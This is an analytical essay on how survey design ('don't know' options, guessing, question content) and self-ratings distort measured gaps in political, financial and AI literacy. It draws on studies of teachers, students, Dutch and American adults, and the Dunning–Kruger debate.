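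Shen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Mechanical Turk, the one platform where Brown and Pope found "don't know" answers hiding real knowledge, and they do not discuss this problem. Some of the answers that disappeared when respondents could choose "don't know" may have reflected real knowledge, so the conclusion that partisans know even less than polls suggest is weaker than the conclusion that guessing inflates the gap.

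The results for men and women were inconsistent. The first survey had no significant gender gap to begin with, and women were if anything slightly ahead. Offering "don't know" and discouraging guesses put women at a significant disadvantage in one version but not in the other. Shen and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, which varied the number and difficulty of the answer options. Offering five options instead of three cut the share of right answers by 12 points, and harder options cut it by 22. Neither change significantly narrowed the gap between men and women. If men's lead came mostly from lucky guesses, making such guesses less likely should have reduced it.

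### Which facts the questions are about

Everything so far assumes that the questions are fair. Kathleen Dolan and others have argued since about 2011 that the usual political knowledge questions favour men, because they limit politics to parties, parliaments and the people who run them. Patrick Kraft and Dolan have since proposed a framework for writing question sets balanced between the sexes.

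*Is it Simply Gender* (Ferrín, Fraile and García-Albacete, 2018) tested the claim on 2,962 Spaniards, who answered 33 questions face to face in December 2012. Men led by about 10 points on questions about politicians and parties, and by the same margin on the economy. They led by only about 4 points on how democratic institutions work, and women led by 2 on specific policies. The largest gaps, of 16 points, were on recognising a trade union's logo and naming the party of a left-wing leader. Women did as well as men or better on the age at which free schooling begins and on where to go for a health card.

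A survey that asked only about politicians and parties would therefore show a gap of 10 points among these people, and one that gave half its questions to policies would show a gap of about 4, even though their knowledge is the same. *A matter of content* finds that gender gaps in political interest and in willingness to express knowledge also depend heavily on what researchers ask about.

The 2018 paper also reports that men's lead is smaller on open questions, which seems to contradict the 2017 experiments. Their raw average lead was 2.1 points on seven open questions and 5.2 on 26 closed ones, but the two sets asked about different things. The experiments are the better guide because they varied the format deliberately.

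In the 2015 poll of 804 Ohio voters, the effect of offering "don't know" on the gender gap also depended on the topic. Miller, the political scientist who reported the poll and who wants surveys to drop the option, compared a random half of the voters, who were offered it, with the other half, who were not. Among those offered it, men led by 8.2 points on national politics, but women led by nearly 11 on government programmes. Neither difference was statistically significant among the other half. On state politics, there was no gap in either half.

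Miller explains the first result by women's reluctance to guess. That cannot explain the second result, in which women did better when "don't know" was an option. Either men were more reluctant to guess about government programmes, or something else shrank both gaps.

Guessing may be part of the explanation. If everyone must answer and people guess at random when they don't know, a group that knows a share K of the answers scores K + (1 − K)/k on questions with k options, and a true gap between two groups shrinks to (1 − 1/k) of its size. Miller's questions had three options, so an 11-point gap would show up as about 7 points and an 8-point gap as about 5. With only about 400 people in each half of the sample, differences of that size can easily miss statistical significance. Miller considers inflated scores a minor drawback given the fairer comparison, but guessing also makes the measured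 gap smaller than the real one.

### Can people simply rate their own political knowledge?

A survey with no room for a quiz could ask people to rate their own knowledge of politics. Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé argue in *Do Citizens Know What They Don't Know* that the accuracy of these ratings also matters outside surveys, because people who know little but feel sure of themselves have no reason to look anything up and are less likely to accept corrections.

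Self-ratings seem an unreliable substitute for tests when comparing men with women. Ferrín and colleagues cite psychological research in which women rated their scientific ability and test performance lower than men rated theirs, though women performed as well on average. If the same happens with politics, self-ratings will show a gap even where a test would find none.

A "don't know" answer is itself a self-report about one fact. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people saying "don't know" explains about half the variation in how confident the others were in their answers. When many people decline a question, the rest tend to be unsure too. "Don't know" answers are much less useful for judging whether one person knows more than another. Asking people how certain they are of each answer is safer than asking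 how much they know in general, because certainty earns credit only when the answer is right. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* reports that this format treats men and women similarly even when "don't know" is an option.

### The same people under different rules

Most "don't know" answers seem to reflect a real lack of knowledge. Some hide knowledge, and these are more common among cautious people. But every alternative has its own bias, as the example of Rosa and Emil shows. Suppose this time that they take a test of ten questions with four options each, and that Emil knows six of the answers and Rosa knows four. Emil declines to answer when he is unsure and the test allows it, and he feels completely certain of only three of his six answers. Rosa guesses whenever she doesn't know, and is certain of the four she does know.

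| Rule | Emil | Rosa | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each really knows | 6 | 4 | Emil, by 2 |
| "Don't know" offered and scored as wrong | 6 | 5.5 | Emil, by 0.5 |
| No "don't know" option | 7 | 5.5 | Emil, by 1.5 |
| Only certain and correct answers count | 3 | 4 | Rosa, by 1 |
| Share right among answers given | 100% | 55% | Emil, by 45 points |

The same arithmetic applies to AI quizzes as to political ones. If an AI quiz offers "don't know", a cautious group will seem to know less than it does. If the quiz drops the option, a real difference between groups will look smaller than it is, and on two-option questions such as "real or fake?" it will look half as large. Certainty scoring rewards confident people when they are right.

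The choice of questions affects who scores well, whatever the rule for "don't know" answers. A question about a chatbot's "temperature" setting favours teachers who read about the technology, much as the union logo question favoured Spanish men. A question about when it is safe to paste a pupil's report into a chatbot might favour a different group.

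## Do people's ratings of their own AI literacy match their test scores?

People's ratings of their own AI literacy match their test scores only weakly in the studies that collected both from the same people. Such studies are rare because until recently researchers had few tests to compare self-ratings with. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) covered work up to June 2024 and found 16 scales, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen were self-reports and three had right and wrong answers.

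Lintner also graded the evidence behind each scale. Most scales had good evidence that their items were statistically consistent with one another, but few developers had asked the intended users whether the items were relevant and clear. None had estimated measurement error, which an employer would need to know to tell whether a rise from 3.4 to 3.8 after a course was real.

Researchers have written more tests since then. GLAT has 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI for university students. AICOS has 51 questions for adults. Its newer 12-question short form has norms from 2,131 German speakers, whose median score was 8. Verí also describes a 26-question test by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, who tried it on 800 adults in Israel. Some of its questions are about interpreting information that AI systems produce, and people who knew more about how to do this tended to trust generative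 AI less.

Most instruments are still self-reports, though. *Landscape of AI Literacy Assessments*, a conference paper from April 2026, reviewed 23 instruments and found few with objective questions. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* calls a set of 12 self-ratings an "ideal instrument" for assessing AI literacy. It supports this with the scale's internal consistency of 0.88, which a scale that measured only confidence could also reach.

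### What Taiwanese teachers thought they knew

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. In February 2025 they sent a survey to more than 2,000 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Of the 358 who finished the test, 288 also completed the self-ratings. The researchers wrote both parts around the same four dimensions. After they dropped items that fitted badly, 13 self-rating statements and 18 test questions remained.

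The statements fell into the four intended groups: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. The test questions fell into only three, which Zhang and colleagues call conceptual understanding, capability evaluation (judging what AI can do), and practical and ethical use. The dimensions of the two measures therefore match only roughly.

The 12 correlations between teachers' four kinds of self-rating and three kinds of test score ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between their ratings of their conceptual knowledge and their scores on the conceptual questions. With a correlation of 0.24, if two teachers are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating will also have the higher test score about 58% of the time.

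Most of the teachers' ratings correlated more strongly with another part of the test than with the matching part, which would be unlikely if teachers knew their own strengths. Their ratings of their skill in using AI correlated at 0.10 with the practical questions but at 0.18 with the conceptual ones. Their ratings on ethics correlated at 0.11 with practical and ethical use and at 0.23 with conceptual understanding. The ratings seem to slightly reflect general knowledge about AI, and to reflect very little of what a particular teacher is good or bad at.

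Measurement error might explain some of this. The conceptual ratings had a reliability of 0.77, and the least reliable part of the test had a reliability of 0.63. Even if the conceptual questions were as unreliable as that part, perfectly reliable measures would have raised the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.34.

Zhang and colleagues then used latent profile analysis, a method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. It produced six profiles.

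| Teachers | Self-ratings | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | High | Lower |
| 40 | Fairly high | High |
| 59 | Low | Near average |
| 47 | Average | Fairly high |
| 62 | Near average | Near average |
| 37 | Near average | Near average |

They describe the 43 as overestimating their competence and the 59 as underestimating it. They call the 47 balanced, although these teachers also rated themselves lower than their scores would suggest. If those 47 are counted as underestimating too, 106 teachers rated themselves too low and 43 too high.

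"High" and "low" here are relative to the other teachers in the sample, so the study can't show whether teachers as a whole overrate or underrate themselves. The 43 teachers who rated themselves high but scored low also need not be a distinct type. If ratings and scores were unrelated, chance alone would put about 32 of the 288 teachers in the top third for self-rating and the bottom third for test score, and we would expect a group of roughly that size from a weak correlation.

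The paper is inconsistent about whether overestimation is more common among teachers with AI literacy training or those without. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 186 teachers with earlier training and 102 without. Among the trained teachers, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but had average or lower scores, 38 gave themselves low ratings but had average scores, and 73 were fairly high on both. Among the untrained, 39 were high on both, 30 were low on both, and 33 had average ratings with slightly lower scores, a gap the researchers call modest. In their results, they conclude that only trained teachers overestimated themselves, but in their discussion they write that overestimation was milder among trained teachers than untrained ones and associate training with "more balanced self-assessment".

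These accounts can't both be right, and the profiles support the one in the results section. No untrained teacher was in a group the researchers classed as overestimating. So trained teachers in this study overrated themselves more, but the training may not have caused this, because confident teachers may be more likely to sign up for courses.

The comparison is also shaky because the paper's counts conflict. Its description of all 358 respondents implies that about 144 had earlier training (a third of the 261 working teachers and 59% of the 97 trainees). But in its analysis of 288 of those people, the number is 186, so one of the figures must be wrong.

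### The same gap in Germany and Kentucky

Among 514 German-speaking adults, the correlation between AICOS test scores and self-ratings was 0.04. Markus and colleagues had said beforehand that they would count a correlation of 0.20 or less in the test's favour, because earlier research had found that people's knowledge is only weakly related to how much they think they know. This is a weak check on the test's quality, since a test full of bad questions would easily meet the same criterion.

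Other results make it unlikely that a flawed test explains the low correlation. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test, although 13 of the 51 AICOS questions came from the same two sources as that test, which probably raised the figure. People with a computer science background scored almost half a standard deviation higher than everyone else. The self-ratings and the test were also both fairly reliable, and correcting for their measurement errors would raise the correlation between them only from 0.04 to 0.05.

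Two more German results come from the same research group. *Meta AI literacy scale*, a study of 120 adults, developed the short self-rating questionnaire that Markus and colleagues used. Verí reports that the study found a correlation of 0.21 between self-ratings and a knowledge test, and that the correlation for the 12-question version of AICOS was 0.05.

Verí pooled the three correlations and got 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.16. This estimate is less reliable than it looks because the short-form study carries 77% of the weight and its reported numbers are inconsistent. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.11 for the correlation of 0.05, but with all 2,131 participants the p-value should be about 0.02. A p-value of 0.11 would fit a sample of about 1,000, so perhaps only some participants completed both measures. Verí does not resolve this. Without that study,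 the pooled correlation rises to 0.11, but two studies are too few to estimate it precisely.

An American study gives some idea of whether the German results hold elsewhere. In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) surveyed students at the University of Louisville in Kentucky during their first week of an engineering degree. They kept 212 responses after removing unfinished and careless ones. Each student answered 11 questions from GLAT and rated themselves on statements such as "I can skillfully use Generative AI tools to help me with my daily work."

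The correlation between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their test scores was 0.07 and was not statistically significant. The test was short and had a reliability of 0.53, so measurement error could partly explain the weak correlation, but correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.11.

Das and colleagues also split the students by how much they had used generative AI before. The more experienced half rated themselves higher (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but got about half a question fewer right out of 11 (55% against 60%). Experience explained only 2% of the variation in test scores. Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may build confidence without building understanding. But few of these students were frequent users. Of the 101 in the more experienced half, 59 described their use as moderate and only nine chose one of the top two levels.

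| Study | People | Correlation between self-ratings and test scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Meta AI literacy scale* | 120 German-speaking adults | 0.21 |
| Markus and colleagues | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.04 |
| Short form of AICOS, as reported by Verí | Up to 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 288 Taiwanese teachers | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Das and colleagues | 212 American engineering students | 0.07 |

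*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) found a correlation of −0.39 among students on a database course, but with only 13 students this could easily be chance. All these correlations are across individuals, so they don't show whether self-ratings exaggerate the gaps between groups, such as men and women.

### Which measure predicts how well people use AI?

Self-ratings and test scores could disagree because people misjudge themselves or because the tests cover the wrong things. For example, a teacher who has used a chatbot every day for two years may be right to call herself skilled even if she never learned what a "token" is. To find out which measure to trust, researchers need to compare both with a third measure, preferably performance on a task that people do with AI.

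*GLAT* did this with 83 students who had medical, nursing or other healthcare backgrounds. They took the GLAT test, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and did a short test of reading charts. They then studied three charts about a simulated hospital ward, which showed how two nurses divided their time, who talked to whom, and where the nurses stood as they spoke. The students wrote 100 words about what they saw and answered six multiple-choice questions. They did this task once unaided, then again with new data and a chatbot to help. The 355 students in the paper's headline figures took only the GLAT test, to check its reliability.

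Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better on the chatbot-assisted task, with the other measures held constant. The estimate for self-rated ChatGPT skill was −0.16 and not statistically significant. The 95% intervals, calculated from the regression figures, are about 0.01 to 0.43 for GLAT and −0.36 to 0.04 for self-rated skill. Self-rated skill was therefore probably of little or no use for predicting performance on this task, while the link between GLAT scores and performance could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

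There are other reasons for caution. Chart-reading ability predicted the assisted score better than GLAT did (0.32). Students' unaided scores hardly predicted their assisted scores (0.10, not significant), even though the two tasks were nearly the same, so the scores were probably noisy. GLAT, unlike the self-ratings, also shares a multiple-choice format with part of the task. Careful readers who are good at such questions will tend to do well on both, and the statistical controls may not remove all of that advantage.

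AICOS has weaker evidence of this kind. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with a five-question quiz on computing. This shows that people who know about AI also tend to know about computers, but the quiz didn't measure how well they work with a chatbot. Markus and colleagues do not report how self-ratings correlated with the quiz, so we can't tell from their study which measure predicts better.

General tests of AI knowledge have limits too. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) examines whether AI literacy scores predict how well people do tasks like those in their jobs. According to Verí, the study took place in a US Navy robotics training programme, where a scenario modelled on the job revealed more about trainees' applied AI literacy than general tests did.

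Verí also describes a self-report scale that did predict what people do. Lau and colleagues wrote its 13 statements about checking AI answers, wanting to understand them, and reflecting on responsible use, and tested it in six studies with 1,341 people. People with higher scores checked claims more often and in more ways, and were more accurate in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant.

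This scale may have worked because of its wording. People can say whether they usually check a chatbot's sources just by remembering what they did last week, but to say whether they are skilled with AI, they need some idea of what skill looks like and how other people do, and most users have been told neither. If this is right, the problem is with self-ratings of ability, and questions about habits may deserve more trust.

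### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

Das and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the Dunning–Kruger effect, and Zhang and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation. The name comes from a 1999 paper, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, in which Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked how well they thought they had done. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that the least skilled students overrated themselves because people need the same skills to do a task well and to notice when they have done it badly.

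But random numbers can produce the same pattern. Suppose we roll two dice for each of several hundred people and call the first number the self-rating and the second the test score. The ratings are unrelated to the scores, but people who score 1 have an average rating of about 3.5, so they seem to overrate themselves by about 2.5 points, and people who score 6 seem to underrate themselves by the same amount. This happens whenever researchers subtract a score from an unrelated rating and then compare the difference with the score, because a low score makes the difference larger whatever the rating is. If ratings and scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the difference will have a correlation of about −0.71 with the score.

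The dice results do resemble one kind of real error. If everyone claims to be slightly above average whatever they know, the lowest scorers' ratings really are further from the truth than most, which matters to anyone deciding who needs a course. But the lowest scorers are no worse at judging themselves than the highest scorers, because the highest scorers would give the same rating if they knew nothing. The correlations in the AI studies are low enough that the data look much like this.

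A similar pattern appears even when people judge their own ability perfectly. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 8 of 20 questions right on average, and Cleo and Dan would each get 12. All four know this and say so. On the test, luck raises or lowers each score by two.

| Person | Expected score | Self-estimate | Score on the day | Estimate minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
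| Ben | 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Cleo | 12 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Dan | 12 | 12 | 14 | −2 |

Ana, who has the lowest score, seems to overrate herself, and Dan, who has the highest, seems to underrate himself. In the middle, the differences between Ben's and Cleo's ratings and scores cancel out. This is regression to the mean. People with very low scores have had bad luck more often than good, so their next score tends to be nearer the average.

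Short tests make low scorers appear to overrate themselves even more. In the engineering study, the average score was 58%, the standard deviation was 19 points and the reliability was 0.53. A student who scored 39% could therefore expect about 48% on an equivalent test. If she had correctly estimated 48%, she would still seem to have overrated herself by nine points.

Researchers can avoid the second problem by using two tests, or two halves of one. They sort people by their scores on the first and compare their estimates with their scores on the second, which luck on the first doesn't affect. Ana would, on average, get 8 the second time, as she estimated. Splitting one test works only if it is reasonably long, because each half must be reliable enough to be useful.

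Using two tests won't fix the problem in the dice example, where the ratings are unrelated to any score. To fix it, researchers should plot the ratings against the scores instead of subtracting one from the other. If the least skilled are the worst judges of themselves, their ratings should follow their scores less closely, or scatter more widely, than those of the most skilled. In their 2020 paper *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for both patterns in 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence and found little evidence of either.

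The estimate and the score also have to be in the same units to be compared. Das and colleagues converted answers on a seven-point agreement scale to a range from 0 to 1, and noted that the average (0.64) was higher than the average share of right answers (0.58). But a student who "somewhat agrees" that she can use AI tools has not estimated what share of the questions she got right. It would be better to ask people how many questions they think they got right. Asking how sure they are of each answer would be better still, because it shows both whether they are overconfident and whether they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

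In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then estimate their scores. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, disappeared. A second study with 452 people had similar results. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but because they had rated their own literacy, this finding is best read as applying to people who believe they understand AI.

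The regression objection does not apply to the comparisons by experience, because Das and colleagues sorted students by how much they had used AI, not by their scores. The finding of Fernandes and colleagues does not depend on sorting people by score either. Together with the results for trained teachers in Taiwan, these findings suggest that exposure to AI raises confidence faster than it raises knowledge. The evidence for this is thin, but it is better than the evidence that the people who know least about AI overestimate their knowledge the most.

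### What self-reports measure well

Self-reports can help explain why some teachers avoid AI tools, but they also have other uses. Verí lists needs analysis, confidence profiles and perceived change among their proper uses. A school that runs a course to make nervous teachers willing to try a chatbot should measure their confidence before and after it, because a test of how language models work would not show whether the course had achieved its aim.

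The engineering students' answers suggest that self-ratings reflect some real differences between people. The experienced half rated themselves well above the others at using AI tools (0.70 against 0.53) and at evaluating them (0.67 against 0.54). The two halves did not differ significantly on awareness and ethics, where extra practice gives less reason for confidence. If students had simply rated themselves highly out of vanity, the gap should have appeared in all four areas.

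Self-ratings also suit studies of who intends to use AI. *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* models self-rated AI literacy as affecting nurses' belief in their own abilities, then their attitudes, and finally whether they plan to use AI. Self-rating is reasonable here if we read the score as confidence, since a nurse who thinks she can't handle a tool will probably avoid it however well she would do on a test. But such studies may overstate the link, because when people rate their literacy, attitudes and intentions on the same kind of scale, anyone inclined to agree with statements will score high on all three.

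In 2025, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. They attributed this to a sense that AI is magical, which tends to fade as people learn more about it. A hospital that wants to predict which nurses will take up a new tool may therefore get opposite answers from a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test. Both answers could be correct, because confidence and lack of knowledge can each make people keen to use AI.

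People's own sense of whether they need training is also a good guide to who will sign up for it, which organisers need to know. In Taiwan, the 59 teachers who rated themselves low but scored near average would probably attend a course, while the 43 who rated themselves high but scored lower would probably not. An organiser who selects participants by self-rating alone will spend much of the budget reassuring teachers whose scores are already near average.

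Self-ratings are harder to use in hiring. *Meta AI literacy scale* lists personnel selection among the purposes for which practitioners need valid instruments. But applicants can easily tell which answers an employer wants, and the evidence so far suggests that even honest applicants would have little idea where they belong on the scale.

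## Are the gaps in AI knowledge between groups real?

Women could, on average, know as much about AI as men but rate their knowledge too low or decline to answer too many questions about it. Researchers have tested both possibilities in other fields. Changing the method of measurement mostly eliminated the gap between men and women in internet skills, but most of the gap in financial knowledge remained.

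### Men and women on the early web

*Differences in Actual and Perceived Online Skills* (Hargittai and Shafer, 2006) describes a study of 100 internet users from Mercer County, New Jersey, who came to a university in 2001 and 2002 and looked for eight things online, including tax forms, a used car, children's art and a website comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. The sample was unusually good for research of this kind because the researchers wrote to random addresses and picked one person at random in each household, and 58.5% of those chosen took part.

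Participants had no time limit, and the researcher encouraged those who gave up to try again. The average task completion rate was 84%. Women's rate was about four percentage points lower than that of men of the same age, education, income and web experience, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Men's self-ratings, however, were higher than women's, averaging 2.1 against 1.7 on a scale from 0 (not at all skilled) to 4 (expert). No woman called herself an expert, and no man called himself not at all skilled. After adjusting for age, experience and the other factors, women rated themselves 0.36 points lower than men. When Hargittai and Shafer also adjusted for how many tasks each person had completed, the gap was still 0.33, so differences in what people could do explained very little of it.

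With only 100 people, the results are compatible with women doing anywhere from ten points worse to three points better than men on the tasks. Hargittai and Shafer also compared men and women who spent the same time online each week, which would hide any skill gap caused by women having less practice.

### A financial quiz asked twice

People can't find a tax form online by guessing, and participants who were encouraged to keep trying had little chance to hold back out of caution. On a quiz about money, people can guess, or they can answer "don't know" when they are unsure. *Gender Differences in Financial Literacy* (Lusardi, 2021) compares four countries where surveys asked the same three questions. Men were more likely than women to get all three right, by 16 percentage points in the United States, 20 in the Netherlands, 13 in Germany and 18 in Canada. Women were more likely to answer "don't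 know" at least once, by 16, 17, 13 and 19 points respectively. These differences are so similar that "don't know" answers might seem to explain the whole gap in correct answers.

Bucher-Koenen, Alessie and colleagues (2025), in *Fearless Woman*, tested this on 1,532 Dutch adults. In May 2012 they asked the three questions in the usual way, with a "don't know" option. One was about compound interest, one was about inflation, and the third asked whether shares in a single company are usually a safer investment than a fund that holds many companies' shares. About six weeks later they asked the same people the same questions without the "don't know" option, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

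The share of men with three right answers rose from 58% to 75%, and the share of women rose from 29% to 60%. The gap fell by about half, from 29 points to 15.

But part of that fall is an artefact, because when everyone has to answer, lucky guesses make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, dividing the gap in the second survey by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of options, corrects for this.

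| Question | Options | Men's lead with "don't know" | Men's lead without it | Lead without it, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3 | 7.5 points | 3.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Inflation | 3 | 9.2 points | 6.2 points | 9.3 points |
| Spreading risk | 2 | 27.5 points | 9.3 points | 18.6 points |

Across the three questions, the correction shrinks the gap by about a quarter. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues fitted a latent class model to both sets of answers and the confidence ratings, and attributed about 30% of the gap to confidence and 70% to knowledge. Their model assumes that, among people with similar backgrounds, those who know an answer are no more confident than those who don't. That is hard to believe, because on the risk question, people who had been right in May later gave their answer an average confidence of 5.55, compared with 4.85 for people who had been wrong.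 Still, the simple correction doesn't use the confidence ratings and gives a similar figure, so the 30% estimate is probably not far off.

The experiment also offers evidence in the dispute over whether people who answer "don't know" often know the answer. Among people who had answered "don't know" to the question about risk, 68% of the women and 73% of the men picked the right answer when they had to choose, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the inflation question, 62% of the women and 67% of the men did, compared with an expected 33%. If those who didn't know the answer guessed at random, between a third and just over half of the people who declined a question knew its answer. Sturgis, Allum and Smith found no similar hidden knowledge on political questions.

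The kind of question may explain the difference. Somebody who is unsure about compound interest can still work out that €100 growing at 2% a year for five years must come to more than €102, but they can't work out the name of a foreign leader they don't know.

In these data, the men who declined to answer had at least as much hidden knowledge as the women who declined. Women lost more marks because they declined more often. On the question about risk, 55% of women and 30% of men chose "don't know".

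Bucher-Koenen and colleagues also considered the opposite explanation, that men scored higher in May because they bluffed. They rejected it partly because men changed their answers less between the two surveys, and bluffers should change theirs a lot. This is weak evidence, because people who know an answer don't change it and more of the men knew the answers.

### What Americans say about AI and what they get right

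The Pew Research Center ran the best-known national quiz on AI in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a survey of 11,004 US adults. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports both what respondents said about themselves and how they did on six questions. Each question asked which of four things uses AI, with "not sure" as a fifth option. The one on music, for example, offered a recommended playlist (the right answer), shuffle play, a Bluetooth connection and streaming over wireless internet. Respondents got 3.7 questions right on average.

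| Group | Said they had heard "a lot" about AI | Average score out of 6 | All six right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 37% | 4.0 | 38% |
| Women | 17% | 3.3 | 23% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 33% | 3.9 | 35% |
| Aged 65 and over | 19% | 3.0 | 18% |
| Postgraduate degree | 37% | 4.7 | 53% |
| High school or less | 19% | 2.7 | 14% |

In self-reports, the gap between men and women is 20 points, slightly wider than the 18-point gap between people with postgraduate degrees and people who never went beyond high school. On the quiz, the education gap is nearly three times as large as the gap between men and women.

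The order of some groups reverses between self-reported awareness of AI and measured knowledge. Black adults were slightly more likely than White adults to say they had heard a lot about AI (28% against 24%) but answered fewer questions correctly on average (2.8 against 3.9). People aged 30 to 49 were slightly less likely than under-30s to say they had heard a lot, but scored slightly higher. Having heard a lot about AI is not the same as knowing a lot about it, and Kennedy and colleagues do not separate race from education or income in these figures.

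Respondents also reported how often they interact with AI, but their answers depend on knowing where AI is used. Someone who doesn't know that a spam filter uses AI will leave out something that happens to them every day. Of the people who got all six questions right, 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Men gave this answer more often than women (32% against 23%), and part of that gap could reflect differences in knowledge of where AI is used rather than in how often people encounter it.

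A more recent psychological study, *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, found that women rated their knowledge and use of AI lower than men did and reported more anxiety about it. It did not test knowledge, so the knowledge gap it found is only in self-ratings.

### Who rates themselves above their scores

A large survey in Canada suggests how much of a gap in AI knowledge between groups self-rating alone could create. The OECD tests adults in many countries on literacy, numeracy and problem solving, then asks them what share of the questions they think they got right, in five bands from 20% or less to more than 80%. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) analysed the answers of 10,455 Canadians.

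People with higher scores generally gave higher estimates, but the relationship was loose, and 69% of people chose one of the top two bands. Among people with the same proficiency, the same reported effort and similar backgrounds, women's odds of choosing a higher band were less than half of men's. A woman's estimate resembled that of a man whose proficiency was about 0.6 standard deviations lower. Adults with a bachelor's degree gave higher estimates than equally proficient adults who had stopped after secondary school.

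Das, Leduc and Guha modelled the estimate that people at each level of proficiency usually give, rather than subtracting scores from estimates, which is a flaw in many studies of the Dunning–Kruger effect. They classed the tenth of people furthest above the usual estimate as overconfident. By that definition, 12.1% of men and 8.3% of women were overconfident. They also estimated rates for a few combinations of sex, age and education. The highest was 14.6%, for men aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree, and the lowest was 5.3%, for women aged 55 and over with little schooling. Overconfident people were spread almost evenly from the least proficient fifth of adults to the most proficient.

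The definition fixes the total at about one in ten, so these percentages don't show how many Canadians overrate themselves. They would look the same if men judged themselves correctly and women were too modest. The finding on graduates is less secure than the one on sex. The proficiency scores contain error, which weakens their measured link with confidence, as Das, Leduc and Guha note. Some of the confidence that graduates owe to real ability may therefore be counted as overconfidence.

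The survey did not ask about AI. Das, Leduc and Guha use overconfidence as a stand-in for the risk that people will trust AI too much, and they say it doesn't measure that risk. Confidence was no higher in occupations more exposed to AI, although the researchers could classify jobs only into nine very broad groups. But in a sample a hundred times larger than the one from New Jersey, the survey found the same tendency for women to rate themselves below equally able men. If this holds for AI, self-ratings of AI skill will favour men.

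### What "not sure" may be hiding

A test would not necessarily be fair either. Before the six questions, the Pew survey told people to select "not sure" if they didn't know the answer, which strongly encouraged them to decline. Between 20% and 27% did so on each question, and on five of the six, "not sure" was more common than all the wrong answers combined. Women chose it more often than men on every question. Kennedy and colleagues note that this is consistent with earlier research on scientific and political knowledge, but do not say how large the difference was.

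Without those figures, only a rough calculation is possible. On average, people gave about one wrong answer and 1.3 "not sure" answers. Suppose men and women gave the same number of wrong answers, so that women's 0.7 fewer correct answers were all extra "not sure" answers. If "not sure" hid as much knowledge as "don't know" did in the Dutch experiment, the true gap would be between 0.3 and 0.5 questions. It would be smaller still if men had guessed more, because some of their correct answers would then have been luck. If men and women did give the same number of wrong answers, the gap would disappear only if everyone who answered "not sure" knew the answer.

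Journalists are most likely to quote the share of people who got all six questions right, which was 38% of men and 23% of women. Hesitation affects this figure much more than the average score, because a single "not sure" is enough to lose a perfect score. Suppose that 38% of women also knew all six answers, but that women ticked "not sure" on 8% of the questions they could have answered. If those hesitations were scattered at random, 23% of women would have a perfect score, as the survey found. The same hesitation would produce less than half of the gap in average scores.

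The education gap would remain even if people knew the answers to half the questions they missed, whether they answered wrongly or chose "not sure". Adults with postgraduate degrees would still be a full question ahead of those who finished at high school or earlier, which is more than the measured gap between men and women.

The quiz can't show how much of the gap by sex comes from caution, because everyone saw the "not sure" option. The item response model that Kennedy and colleagues fitted makes no allowance for guessing and gives each question the same difficulty for men and women. They report no check for differential item functioning. An AI quiz that left out "not sure" for a random half of its respondents could measure the effect of caution, as the Dutch researchers did for financial knowledge. With a sample as large as Pew's, it would not need to ask anyone twice.

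### Is there reason to expect women to be more cautious about AI?

The closest evidence is about attitudes. Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and published the results in the journal PNAS Nexus in January 2026. According to Caltech, where one of the researchers works, they collected the data in November 2023 from a volunteer panel run by the polling company YouGov.

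Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes a study that measured attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth the same on average, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly should take the guaranteed money. Women were more averse to risk than men and about 11% more likely to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

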